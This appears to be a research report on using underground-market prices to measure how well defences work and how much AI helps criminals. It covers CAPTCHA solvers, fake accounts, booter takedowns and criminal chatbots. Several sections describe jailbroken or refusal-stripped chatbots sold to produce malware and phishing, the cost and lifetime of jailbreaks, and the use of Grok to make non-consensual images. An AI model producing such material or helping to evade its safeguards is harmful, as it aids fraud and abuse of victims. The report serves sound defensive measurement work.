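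Payment processing cost about a third as much as commissions, so ranking inputs by cost share would understate how much RX-Promotion depended on it. In May 2010, after a complaint from Visa, a bank in Iceland closed the accounts that handled payments for controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers. These drugs had brought in 48% of revenue while payments worked. New accounts in Azerbaijan took twelve weeks to arrange. As a result of the disruption, RX-Promotion paid large fines, lost sales and made a loss in at least one month.

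Cost share doesn't show what happens when an input runs out. Suppose a pharmacy attracts 1,000 orders a day but its bank will process only 600. Halving the price of advertising would raise profit, but the pharmacy would still fill only 600 orders a day. The bank is the bottleneck, the input that limits sales, so making other inputs cheaper can't increase sales until the bank processes more orders. In the formula that relates attack cost to the number of attempts, e would be close to zero.

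### Finding the bottleneck before measuring AI

The same reasoning applies beyond pharmacies. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) surveys earlier research and divides criminal businesses into profit centres and support centres. Profit centres, such as card theft and spam-advertised shops, take money from victims. Support centres sell inputs to other criminals, including hijacked computers, hosting, fake accounts and human labour, such as people who solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

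In one of the researchers' examples, a spammer wants to sell replica handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts from a merchant, who pays for internet addresses, puzzle solvers and phone numbers. The spammer also needs domains, hosting, and an affiliate programme to take payments and ship the bags. All the money comes from people who buy handbags, so if one essential input becomes unavailable or too expensive, the suppliers of the other inputs lose business too.

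Thomas and colleagues collected prices for many of these inputs but were unsure what the prices meant. Some sellers of puzzle solutions charged ten times as much as the main sellers, and it was unclear how widely criminals bought such services. An input's lifetime also matters, because a puzzle solution works only once, while a kit for breaking into web browsers keeps working until its targets install updates.

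Spammers could already buy writing cheaply, paying freelancers $2–4 for an English article of 250–500 words. If Storm's pharmacy campaign had reused one $4 text, getting that text for free would have saved the spammers almost nothing compared with the $25,000 list price for sending the campaign.

Better text might have helped more, but only if people saw it. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let roughly one pharmacy message in 15,000 reach the inbox, and Hotmail let none through. Even if a more persuasive message had attracted ten times as many buyers, an affiliate's commissions would have covered only about half the list price of sending the spam.

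A model could still matter a great deal if it changed the method of attack. Paying a freelancer $2 to write a separate message for each of 350 million addresses would have cost $700 million, so nobody did it. Software can now write individual messages cheaply. If these messages pass the filters that stopped mass mailings, AI has eased a constraint on attackers, and the old price of a reusable template is almost useless for estimating how much they gain.

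The main bottleneck for criminals can also change over time. Fake antivirus programs, which frightened people into paying to remove imaginary viruses, earned criminals about $130 million between 2008 and 2010. The business collapsed in 2011 after banks and investigators froze its payments and dismantled a botnet that distributed the software. Ransomware took its place. The operators of CryptoLocker, the best-known version, took payment in Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers, so they did not need a bank willing to process card payments, which had been the scarce input in 2010.

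Measuring AI uplift from criminal prices therefore requires finding the current bottleneck first. The toll-message fraud, for instance, needs live operators at the phones. If a shortage of operators limits how many cards a gang can steal, a cheaper phishing kit will increase the gang's profit without adding victims. A model that did the operators' job could add many victims even if the price of the kit stayed the same.

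## Prices as a measure of how well a defence works

Some criminal services exist only to get past a defence, such as those that solve the anti-bot puzzles websites set. The price of such a service is therefore a rough measure of the burden the defence places on attackers. The same should be true of safeguards on AI models, which are also defences.

List prices alone can mislead, because what criminals buy often doesn't work. If the seller neither refunds nor replaces failures,

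price per working unit = list price / share of units that work.

### Paying people to solve puzzles

CAPTCHAs are anti-bot puzzles, such as distorted letters to retype. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied services that solve them for spammers. The spammer's software sends the service a picture of the puzzle, a low-paid worker types the answer, and the software enters it on the website. The median answer took 14 seconds.

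The researchers used eight of these services over about five months, sending the same puzzle to all of them every five minutes. List prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles, while accuracy ranged only from about 80% to 90%. Some sellers charged several times the going rate because popular spam programs came with their service built in. When an outside developer connected one such program to a cheaper service, the cost of solving puzzles fell by more than 90%.

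Pay for solving CAPTCHAs had also fallen steeply. Job adverts offered as much as $10 per thousand in 2007, $1.50 in mid-2008, $1 in mid-2009 and commonly $0.75 in 2010. Employers had moved their recruiting from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Spammers did pay less, but the puzzles had not become easier and nobody had found a better way to read the letters. The price of getting past an AI safeguard could likewise fall for reasons unrelated to the safeguard.

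One solving service charged more for a harder puzzle. In December 2009 Microsoft began asking visitors to one of its sites to pick out the cats from a set of cat and dog photographs. Five weeks later the service offered to solve these puzzles for $4 per thousand, double its usual price. It got only 47% of them right, compared with about 90% of ordinary puzzles. If customers paid for wrong answers too, the cost of a thousand correct answers rose by more than the list price did, nearly quadrupling from $2.20 to about $8.60.

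Whether such a burden matters depends on what the attacker earns. Using the revenue estimate from *Spamalytics*, Motoyama's team calculated that a spammer made about $0.00001 per message. At $1 per thousand puzzles solved, the spammer would have to send about 100 messages from a new email account to earn back the cost of its puzzle. If the email provider shut the account before then, the spammer would lose money. A puzzle that is cheap to solve can therefore be useful when another defence limits how long each account lasts.

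### Workers against software

In 2010, software could already solve some CAPTCHAs at almost no cost per puzzle, but human solvers still dominated the trade. One program solved 30% of the early 2008 puzzles from reCaptcha, a widely used puzzle service, and 18% of those from late 2009. Weeks after a blog publicised the program, reCaptcha changed its puzzles again.

Motoyama and colleagues give an example in which a new software solver costs $10,000 to write and gets 30% of puzzles right. Human workers charge $0.50 per thousand answers, so $10,000 buys 20 million. To match that, the software would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before the website changed its puzzles. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried software and found it "a big waste of time".

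AI has weakened both parts of this argument. Programs now break some kinds of CAPTCHA with high success rates, although services with human workers have survived by solving the ones that defeat software. A general model that can read images doesn't need $10,000 of new code for each puzzle, and it may be able to solve a redesigned puzzle on the first day. The attacker still has to pay to run the model. The smaller version of GPT-5.4 costs $0.75 per million input tokens, so if each puzzle takes 1,000 tokens, a thousand puzzles would cost $0.75 before counting the output. That equals the common wage for solving a thousand puzzles in 2010, so AI could replace many of the workers without much change in the price.

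Researchers could use test purchases to find out whether a service still employs people, which its price doesn't show. They could adapt a method Motoyama's team used to find out where workers lived. The team sent puzzles that asked for the current time, in 14 languages. Most workers retyped the question, but 78% of those who gave a recognisable time were in the time zone that covers China.

A very successful defence may leave no price to record. Around 2010, Google began texting codes to people whose sign-ups looked suspicious. Motoyama and colleagues report, on evidence they call anecdotal, that Gmail accounts had typically cost $8 per thousand on the criminal market and then became hard to find at any price. An index that dropped missing listings would not record this success.

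### Fake accounts that don't work

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, measured several defences at once by buying fake Twitter accounts. With Twitter's permission, they bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants over ten months. They spent just over $5,000 (Krebs on Security, 2013), or about four cents an account, which was also the median list price.

Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without, so email confirmation appeared to add $17. Email accounts sold for as little as $5 or $6 per thousand. The rest of the $17 may have been the cost of answering Twitter's confirmation messages, but it could also reflect differences between merchants, since five of them did not reliably confirm addresses.

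Phone verification seemed to be a much larger burden. Thomas and colleagues report that phone-verified accounts on other services cost up to 150 times as much as unverified Twitter accounts. Comparing accounts on the same service is fairer. Phone-verified Facebook accounts cost $0.45 to $1.50, which is 4.5 to 15 times the $0.10 price of Facebook accounts without phone verification. The team did not have permission to buy Facebook accounts, so they could not check that the sellers would deliver them.

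The researchers then helped Twitter remove the merchants' stock. Merchants created accounts with software, which left patterns in the names, the email addresses and the time taken to fill in the sign-up form. The team wrote a program to search all accounts registered over the previous year for these patterns. It identified several million accounts, which Twitter suspended.

Immediately afterwards, the researchers bought 14,067 accounts from ten merchants, and 90% were already suspended. Two weeks later, they bought another 6,879, of which 54% were already suspended. List prices did not rise appreciably.

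The price per working account can be estimated by assuming that the list price stayed at four cents and that 92% of accounts worked before the purge. The 92% figure is cautious because Twitter had eventually suspended 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused.

| Time of purchase | Share that worked | Price per working account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the purge | 92% | 4.3 cents |
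| Immediately after | 10% | 40 cents |
| Two weeks after | 46% | 8.7 cents |

After the purge, the price of a working account rose about ninefold and was still double its old level two weeks later. Someone who tracked only adverts would have concluded that the purge had no effect.

The true increase may have been smaller, because the researchers placed the later orders with the merchants they suspected of holding the largest stockpiles, who had the most to lose. Some merchants also promised to replace faulty accounts within 48 hours. If they kept that promise, they would have borne the cost instead of the buyer. But when the researchers asked for replacements, one merchant said all the stock had been suspended.

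List prices probably stayed the same because the purge destroyed merchants' existing accounts without making new ones more expensive to register. Twitter had not yet added the detection program to its sign-up process. A phone check raises the cost of every new account, so it should have a more lasting effect on prices. AI developers face a similar choice between banning abusive accounts in batches and making new ones harder to open.

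### A daily index of fake verifications

Many platforms now text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors with racks of SIM cards rent out a number for long enough to receive one code. In 2013, vendors advertised this for 10 to 15 cents a number in bulk. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) now tracks the price daily, and it is the closest existing model for a live index of AI-related services. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

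The team found 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of them at a time and keeps others in reserve, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). A program collects each vendor's advertised price and the number of verifications in stock for every combination of country and platform. The average price gives more weight to vendors with more stock.

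Prices differ widely between countries. In the year to July 2025, the average verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. These rules are defences that governments control, and the index can be used to test them. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. If stock falls or prices rise relative to similar countries after the law takes effect, that would suggest it works. Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers. Vendors based in Russia still sell numbers from other countries.

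The price of a verification also differs between platforms. The global average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. These prices reflect demand as well as defences, so WhatsApp's defences aren't necessarily ten times as strong as X's. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover its cost from the platforms in high demand and can then sell verifications for the others cheaply.

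Demand also seems to explain price rises before elections. The researchers examined prices for eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but showed no link with elections for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp users can see the country of an account's phone number, so anyone who wants to pass as a local voter there needs a local number, whereas a Facebook account registered abroad works just as well. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation that influence campaigns drive up prices, though the index can't identify the buyers. Prices can therefore rise by 15% when no platform has improved its checks, so a higher price doesn't necessarily mean a better defence.

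The index also records what vendors advertise, which can differ from what they deliver. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the gap comes from cheap virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise and block. Numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's.

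Weighting by stock makes this worse. Suppose one vendor lists 900,000 virtual numbers at $0.05, of which 21% work, and another lists 100,000 physical ones at $0.30, of which 90% work. The index would show an average of 7.5 cents, but the cheapest working verification would cost 24 cents, from the first vendor. If the platform then blocked nearly all virtual numbers, buyers would have to switch to physical ones at 33 cents per working verification, an increase of 40%, while the index stayed at 7.5 cents.

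The choice of vendors also matters. COTSI's *Methodology* ranks them by web traffic from spring 2023 and favours those whose prices a program can read without logging in. The second-largest vendor was more expensive and required a login, which kept it out of the index. Regular test purchases would correct some of these errors. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, already does this for a related trade. Since 2019, it has repeatedly bought fake engagement, such as likes and comments, and measured how much of it platforms detect and remove.

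### Applying the idea to AI safeguards

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, suggest a similar measure for AI models. Their study of criminal forums includes an advert from the second quarter of 2023 for AI-generated nude images of real women, priced at $1 for one picture and $75 for 90. If image models refuse such requests and are hard to jailbreak, people who lack the skill to do so have to pay someone who has it. The researchers therefore propose that the prices of these services over time could indicate how well some safeguards work.

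One advert can't show a trend. It also doesn't show whether anyone paid, what the pictures looked like or what other sellers charged. Its prices don't follow costs closely either. The seller also offered ten pictures for $8 and 50 for $40, both 80 cents a picture, but charged 83 cents a picture in the largest package.

Even in a long series of prices, a fall could mean that a safeguard had weakened, that computing had become cheaper, or that more sellers had entered, as in the CAPTCHA trade. The seller may never have used a model with safeguards, since open-weight image models can run on a home computer. One way to isolate a safeguard's effect is to compare the price of the forbidden service with that of a permitted one that takes the same work. If an ordinary photo edit costs 20 cents and a forbidden edit of similar difficulty costs 80 cents, the safeguards and the seller's legal risk together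 account for at most about 60 cents. Cheaper computing should lower both prices and leave most of that gap.

A single unrestricted model could make the price collapse. In early 2026 people used the image generator of Grok, a model built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Hughes and colleagues contrast this with the earlier trade, in which a customer had to find a specialist. Few people would pay $1 for something that a mainstream service makes at no extra charge. The paid trade would shrink to the images that service still blocked, even if every other developer's safeguards stayed as strong as before.

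The price therefore depends on the buyer's easiest option. If getting a forbidden image out of one company's model costs $20 but another model makes it for free, the market price will be close to zero. That price is a reasonable measure of how well the public is protected, but a poor measure of how well the first company's defences work. To assess a particular company, researchers would need the price of something specific to it, such as a jailbreak for its model.

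Jailbreak prices also need to be adjusted for how long the jailbreaks last. Hughes and colleagues report that by late 2024, forum members were complaining that most stopped working within a week. A $20 jailbreak costs $1 a day if it lasts 20 days and $5 a day if it lasts four, so a developer who fixed jailbreaks faster could raise attackers' daily cost fivefold without any change in the list price.

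The same correction applies to account bans. COTSI includes OpenAI among its platforms, so it already tracks the cost of verifying a new account, which is one part of what a banned user pays to return. Estimating the full cost would also require the price of any subscription and the number of days the new account survives.

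## Takedowns and vendor turnover in the booter market

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline with unwanted traffic. Police have seized booters in batches since 2018, and three research teams have measured how sellers and attack numbers responded. Their methods can estimate how an event with a known date affects a criminal market. Their results also show that a market can lose and replace many of its sellers while the amount of crime barely changes.

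### How booters work

A customer opens an account, typically pays $10 to $20 for a month, enters the target's internet address and starts the attack. Most attacks last five to ten minutes. They can disconnect a home or disable a website that lacks specialist protection. Many customers are gamers who want to force an opponent offline.

Booters depend on customers who renew. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) analysed leaked records from a small booter called Asylum Stresser, whose income averaged $2,079 a month. New subscriptions brought in $19,356 in total and renewals $16,025. A much larger booter, vDOS, earned more than $597,000 in two years, according to *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017). At its recorded peak, vDOS launched almost 100,000 attacks a month and took in slightly over $30,000 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017), or about 30 cents per attack. Adverts give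 only the subscription price, so calculating the price per attack requires a count of attacks.

Many booters use a method called reflection. They send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. This works with UDP, an internet protocol that doesn't check where a request came from.

Reflection makes the booter trade unusually easy to measure. Researchers run honeypots that imitate the badly configured servers used in reflection attacks, and a booter that tries to use one reveals its victim's address. About three-quarters of booters also publish a running total of their attacks to impress customers. When police seize a booter's domain, they can redirect it to a page that logs every visitor.

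### The effect of closing a forum section

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used five years of honeypot records and 18 months of booters' own attack totals. They checked the honeypot records against leaked logs from Webstresser, a large booter. The honeypots had caught 97% of the logged attacks that used three common kinds of server, but only 33% of all logged attacks that probably used reflection, mainly because they missed most attacks of one type.

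The team also looked for signs that booters had invented their totals. One counter had started at 150,000 instead of zero. Another regularly showed multiples of 1,000, so the researchers excluded it. They then checked whether the weekly figures varied as real counts do, and whether all of a booter's figures shared a common factor, which would suggest the operator was multiplying the true numbers. The ten most active booters passed these tests.

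To estimate the effect of police actions and similar events, the researchers used an interrupted time series. This method models the normal course of a series, including its trend and seasons, and measures how far the series departs from it around an event. Their model for the weekly honeypot count was, in simplified form,

log(expected attacks in week t) = a + b × t + month effect + Easter effect + β₁D₁(t) + β₂D₂(t) + …

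Here a sets the starting level and b sets the weekly growth. Each D equals 1 during the weeks of one dip and 0 otherwise, and its β measures the dip's size. The percentage change in attacks is 100 × (eᵝ − 1).

The model assumes counts follow a negative binomial distribution, in which the variance is μ + αμ² for an expected count of μ. The simpler Poisson distribution sets the variance equal to μ, but attack counts vary more than that, so using it would make the estimates look more precise than they are.

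On 28 October 2016 HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. Over the next 13 weeks, attacks were 30% below the level expected from the model (β = −0.360). The closure made booters harder to find but did not disable their equipment, so the reduced visibility alone seems to have prevented many attacks.

The trend matters to this estimate because attacks were growing by about 1% a week. At that rate, an expected 100 attacks a week at the start would become 114 after 13 weeks, and a 30% reduction would leave 80. Comparing the last week with the first would show a fall of only 20%.

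The main weakness is that the team looked for dips first and then matched them to events. They found five dips in less than three years, and their timeline lists 13 events for that period, so a dip with another cause could easily have fallen near one of them. The forum closure also came seven weeks after police arrested the operators of vDOS.

Differences between countries make it less likely that attack numbers changed by coincidence. After police took down Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning British users that booting is illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those months, while attacks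 on American targets kept rising.

### Testing what booters deliver

Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, bought attacks from four booters and aimed them at a network they had built for the purpose. They could therefore compare the power that a seller promised with the power that arrived. Power here means traffic in gigabits per second (Gbps). One booter sold both a standard and a premium plan:

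| Plan | Price | Promised | Highest delivered | Price per Gbps delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $19.83 | 8–12 Gbps | about 7 Gbps | $2.80 |
| Premium | $178.84 | 80–100 Gbps | about 20 Gbps | $8.90 |

The premium plan cost nine times as much as the other plan but delivered only about three times the traffic. At the advertised speeds, both would have cost about $2 per Gbps. Both plans used the same reflecting servers, but the premium plan sent them requests faster.

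These figures come from very few attacks, only two of which were premium. The strongest attack overloaded the researchers' 10 Gbps connection and interrupted part of the traffic, so its true peak may have been higher.

The FBI seized 15 booter domains on 19 December 2018, including those of two booters that Kopp and colleagues had tested. The team then examined traffic at two internet providers and at an exchange where networks pass traffic to one another. They compared the 30 and 40 days before the seizures with periods of equal length afterwards. Requests to servers that booters use for reflection fell sharply, in one case to less than a quarter of their earlier level. But they found no significant fall in the traffic that reached victims or in the number of systems under attack.

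Collier's team, by contrast, estimated that the same seizures reduced attacks by 32% for ten weeks. The two teams may disagree partly because they counted different things. Kopp's count of systems under attack covered only large attacks that used time (NTP) servers, whereas Collier's team found that the fall was mostly in attacks through another protocol, LDAP. Kopp's data also covered only four months, too short a period to separate the effect of the seizures from seasonal changes. The police had chosen that week for the seizures because attacks usually increase over Christmas, so a flat count could hide a fall relative to the number expected without them.

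### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies a later, larger campaign by American, British and Dutch police. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five returned, after a median of 19 hours, and the other 23 did not. On 5 May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. The December seizures had probably driven out the less committed operators, which would explain why nobody gave up in May.

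Police redirected visitors from the seized domains to the researchers' page. Visitors came from 653,107 internet addresses, a quarter of which were used to visit more than one seized booter. Many customers evidently knew of alternatives. The true share that tried more than one booter was probably higher, because the logs did not record visits to booters that the police had missed. The booters that returned after the December seizures received 80–90% fewer visits than the old sites had.

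Attacks recovered much better than visits did. Vu's team measured attacks using two sets of honeypots (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts from customers of Netscout (which sells protection against these attacks), and the published totals of 207 booters. They applied the same kind of regression as Collier's team. The table converts their coefficients into percentages and marks results statistically significant at the 5% level with an asterisk.

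| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the December 2022 seizures | December 2022 effect | May 2023 effect | Christmas 2021, without a takedown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39%* | +27% | −37%* |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43%* | −33% | +24% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16%* | +3% | −18%* |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13%* | 0% | −9% |

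Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20–40% after the December seizures, for about six weeks at most. The last column suggests that the seizures caused only part of the fall, because attacks in two of the four sources fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit. Still, all four sources recorded a significant fall in December 2022 and only two did the year before, so the seizures probably had some effect.

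None of the sources shows a significant effect in May 2023. The 95% interval for AmpPot runs from a 58% fall to a 9% rise, so a large effect could have gone undetected. The interval for the booters' own totals is only 9% either way, which is much better evidence that little changed.

The booters claimed roughly a thousand times as many attacks as the honeypots recorded. The booters' totals include every kind of attack, and some of the gap may be exaggeration. But constant exaggeration would not affect the estimated percentages. If every booter always tripled its count, the regression would give a higher value of a but the same β.

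### Renamed sellers and shared capacity

Vu's team followed booters' Telegram channels, where operators announced their new addresses, to avoid counting a renamed booter as one exit and one entry. Names also helped the team identify returning booters, since 19 of the 25 that came back after December 2022 had hardly changed theirs.

An old customer account can provide stronger evidence. One of the booters that Kopp's team had tested reappeared three days after the FBI seized it, at a domain registered six months earlier. The researchers' login still worked there, so whoever ran the new site had the old customer records. A failed login is much weaker evidence, because many operators in 2022 erased their records and asked customers to register again. The servers a booter uses for reflection are also weak evidence. Kopp and colleagues found that booters shared some of them and that a booter could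 switch to a new set overnight.

Researchers also have to decide how long to wait before they count a seller as closed. The median delay is 19 hours, but even a month can be too short, since one booter that the FBI seized in December 2018 returned under a similar name the following March. Collier's team searched for new booters only at irregular intervals, so the apparent surges of new sellers in their data partly reflect when they searched.

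Even an accurate count of sellers can be a poor guide to how many attacks the market can supply, because some booters only resell another booter's attacks. vDOS sold attacks to the public and to other booters, one of which, PoodleStresser, appeared to rely on it completely (The Register, 2016). Suppose 20 booters buy their attacks from two wholesalers. If police seize 15 of the 20 and 12 reopen under new names, a naive count would show 15 exits and 12 entries, but the wholesalers could still launch as many attacks as before. Seizing one wholesaler would count as a single exit, but it could halve the market's capacity.

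The actual market was similarly concentrated. Two booters accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks, and both survived the takedowns of 2022 and 2023. In 2018 the largest surviving booter had taken over the seized booters' customers, but these two did not. Most of the recovery came from small new booters, none of which gained a large share.

Turnover has continued since then. The U.S. Justice Department reports in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* (2026) that more than 100 booter domains were seized in four years. Yet two of the services it seized in April 2026 advertised tens of thousands of attacks a day. Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* that the department seized NightmareStresser in September, after seizing another domain connected to it in 2022.

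### Price was not the outcome

None of the three studies tested whether takedowns changed prices. Kopp and colleagues recorded prices only for the plans they considered buying. Collier's team give $10 to $20 as a typical monthly price in 2019, and Vu's team give about $20 for unlimited use in 2025, but the figures are not for matched services, so they can't show a trend. The choice of plan alone could hide any price change, since NightmareStresser's list prices ranged from €25 to €19,999.

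Some operators gave customers extra days to make up for the time their sites were offline, which was the nearest thing to a price response. One free day on a $20 monthly plan is worth about 67 cents. An index of list prices would miss both the lost service and the extra days.

Demand can also fall sharply without a change in the advertised price. When PayPal closed accounts connected to vDOS, the service's monthly attacks fell by about 40%, and Collier and colleagues report that only 11% of customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The inconvenience of paying another way was apparently enough to make the others stop, even if the subscription cost the same.

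### Using these methods for AI

Some events in the AI market have equally clear dates, such as a developer banning a group of accounts or blocking a jailbreak, or police seizing a site that sells a criminal chatbot (a language model advertised as free of restrictions). Researchers could estimate the effects with an interrupted time series if they had already been counting sales or attacks from a source the sellers don't control. They could also buy access to a service, as Kopp did, give it the same harmless test task every month, and compare its price with its performance.

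The release of a new model is harder to study than a takedown because criminals don't all start using the model in the same week. Suppose a release increases attacks by 20%, spread steadily over 18 months. In a market already growing by 1% a week, growth would rise to only about 1.2% a week. Seasonal changes and police raids could easily hide such a small difference, and developers would release several more models in the meantime. A comparison with services that AI should barely affect would help, but the effect would still have no clear starting date.

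Sensors also rarely show whether an attacker used AI. A honeypot receives the same packets whether a person or a model wrote the booter's software, and an email filter can count phishing messages without detecting whether a model drafted them. Researchers could therefore measure a rise in attacks accurately and still not know how much of it to attribute to AI.

Honeypot counts can become misleading when attack methods change. From March 2019, booters' own attack totals kept rising while the honeypot counts levelled off. Collier and colleagues think booters were moving from reflection to botnets, which send traffic straight to the victim and so bypass the honeypots. The four botnets that American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted in March 2026 had infected more than three million devices (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). If AI made botnets easier to build, the honeypots could record fewer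 attacks while the real number rose.

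## Chatbots sold for crime

Criminal chatbots, which sellers advertise as unrestricted, are the most visible AI product in criminal markets, and their prices are easy to collect. Whether those prices show anything about uplift depends on what buyers get. The most thorough evidence of what they get comes from 2023, when researchers bought and tested the chatbots.

### The first wave

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine criminal marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. The title is their short name for a malicious application built on a language model. They collected 13,353 listings using 145 search terms, filtered them with GPT-4 and checked the remaining listings by hand. Only 25 listings, for 14 services, offered a criminal chatbot. The team found another 198 services on Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot, for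 a total of 212 services.

The 14 services charged in different ways. Monthly subscriptions ran from $64.98 to $199. Two services charged a one-time fee, $10 for one and $150 for the other. Two sold messages in bundles, one at $0.78 for 50 and the other at $10 for 100. The remaining two charged in a forum's own tokens.

Lin and colleagues summarise the range as $5 to $199 and compare it with a computer worm that an ordinary malware vendor sold for $399. They conclude that chatbots are a cheaper source of malicious code. The comparison makes chatbots look like a better deal than they are, because the worm is a finished product, while a chatbot's customer still has to test and repair the code it writes. Two months of the most expensive chatbot also cost $398, almost the same as the worm.

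Every service whose underlying model the researchers could identify ran on a model made by someone other than the vendor. The researchers read the source code of some services and watched the network traffic of others. For three, they trained a classifier to recognise a model from its answers, with 87% precision and recall. They found OpenAI models behind six services and a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 with its refusals removed behind a seventh. Customers were mostly paying for a jailbreak or for access to an older model that had not been trained to refuse requests.

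### Price and performance in 2023

The team obtained nine of the 14 services and gave each one 31 malicious requests three times. The requests came from the sellers' adverts. In the table, an answer counts as usable if the code compiled, the email was easy to read or the website loaded, and a standard detection tool did not flag it.

| Service | List price | What it ran on | Usable code | Usable phishing emails | Usable fake websites |
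|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 once | Davinci-003 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Modified Llama 2 | 21% | 13% | 0% |
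| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

The researchers found no clear relation between price and performance. Of the three monthly subscriptions, the cheapest was by far the best at writing code. The chatbots on Poe averaged 25% for usable code and those on FlowGPT averaged 29%, both higher than either of the more expensive subscriptions. The email and website columns are less reliable than the code column because they are based on about 15 answers per service.

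Usable code could still fail in an attack. When the team asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system, 22 of the 50 programs compiled and none broke in. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. That difference alone would suggest negative uplift, but it may be due more to the requests in the adverts than to the models' writing. Most of the chatbots' emails made urgent demands for things like account details, a familiar trick that fewer of the older emails used.

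Today's models would score far higher on all these tests. But price may well remain unrelated to performance, because buyers still have few ways to compare chatbots before paying.

### How much WormGPT earned

The most famous of the 14 services was WormGPT, which appeared in July 2023 at €109 a month. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that WormGPT's creator claimed to have trained the open-weight model GPT-J on malware and phishing material.

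Lin and colleagues estimated WormGPT's income from the payments it received. They identified one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that the service used only to receive payments, and looked them up in the currencies' public records. The addresses received 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. After checking that the amounts matched the advertised prices, they put the total at $28,325.

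That total is probably wrong, because the dollar amounts don't match the coin amounts published beside them. The study values 0.2414 bitcoin at $26,783, or about $111,000 per bitcoin, when the market price in those weeks was roughly $25,000 to $30,000. It also undervalues the ether. At the prices of the time, all the coins together were worth about $10,000 to $12,000. Unless the mistake is in the coin amounts, WormGPT's recorded income was less than half of the published figure. Its true income could have been higher, since the seller may have used other addresses.

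Even a correct total would not show how many people used WormGPT. Lin's team paid for ten services and never received access to WormGPT, FraudGPT or BLACKHATGPT. These three included the most expensive service in the study. Other WormGPT buyers complained on forums that they had not received access either.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The WormGPT name returned around 27 September 2025, when a service calling itself WormGPT 4 began advertising. Unit 42 recorded prices of $50 for a month, $110 for three months, $175 for a year and $220 for life. The lifetime plan costs the same as 4.4 months at the monthly rate, which suggests that the seller didn't expect many customers to stay for long. The plan works out at $73 a month if the service closes after three months and about $9 a month if it lasts two years.

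The €109 and $50 prices are for two different products called WormGPT, so they don't show that the price of one product more than halved in two years. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market survey by another security company, found that the modern versions share no code with the original. Many of them pass the customer's questions to a commercial model such as Grok, along with instructions meant to get around its safeguards.

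Other recent adverts claim more than tests have shown. The figures for APEX AI and MessiahGPT come from Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026), which describes what the security company saw on criminal forums in the first half of 2026.

| Service | List price | What the seller promised | What researchers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month or $220 for life | AI "without boundaries" | It wrote a working script that encrypts PDF files, and a ransom note |
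| KawaiiGPT | Free | A custom-built model | It wrote a phishing email and basic attack scripts |
| APEX AI | $100 a month | Expert help with hacking, card fraud and malware | The service was on sale |
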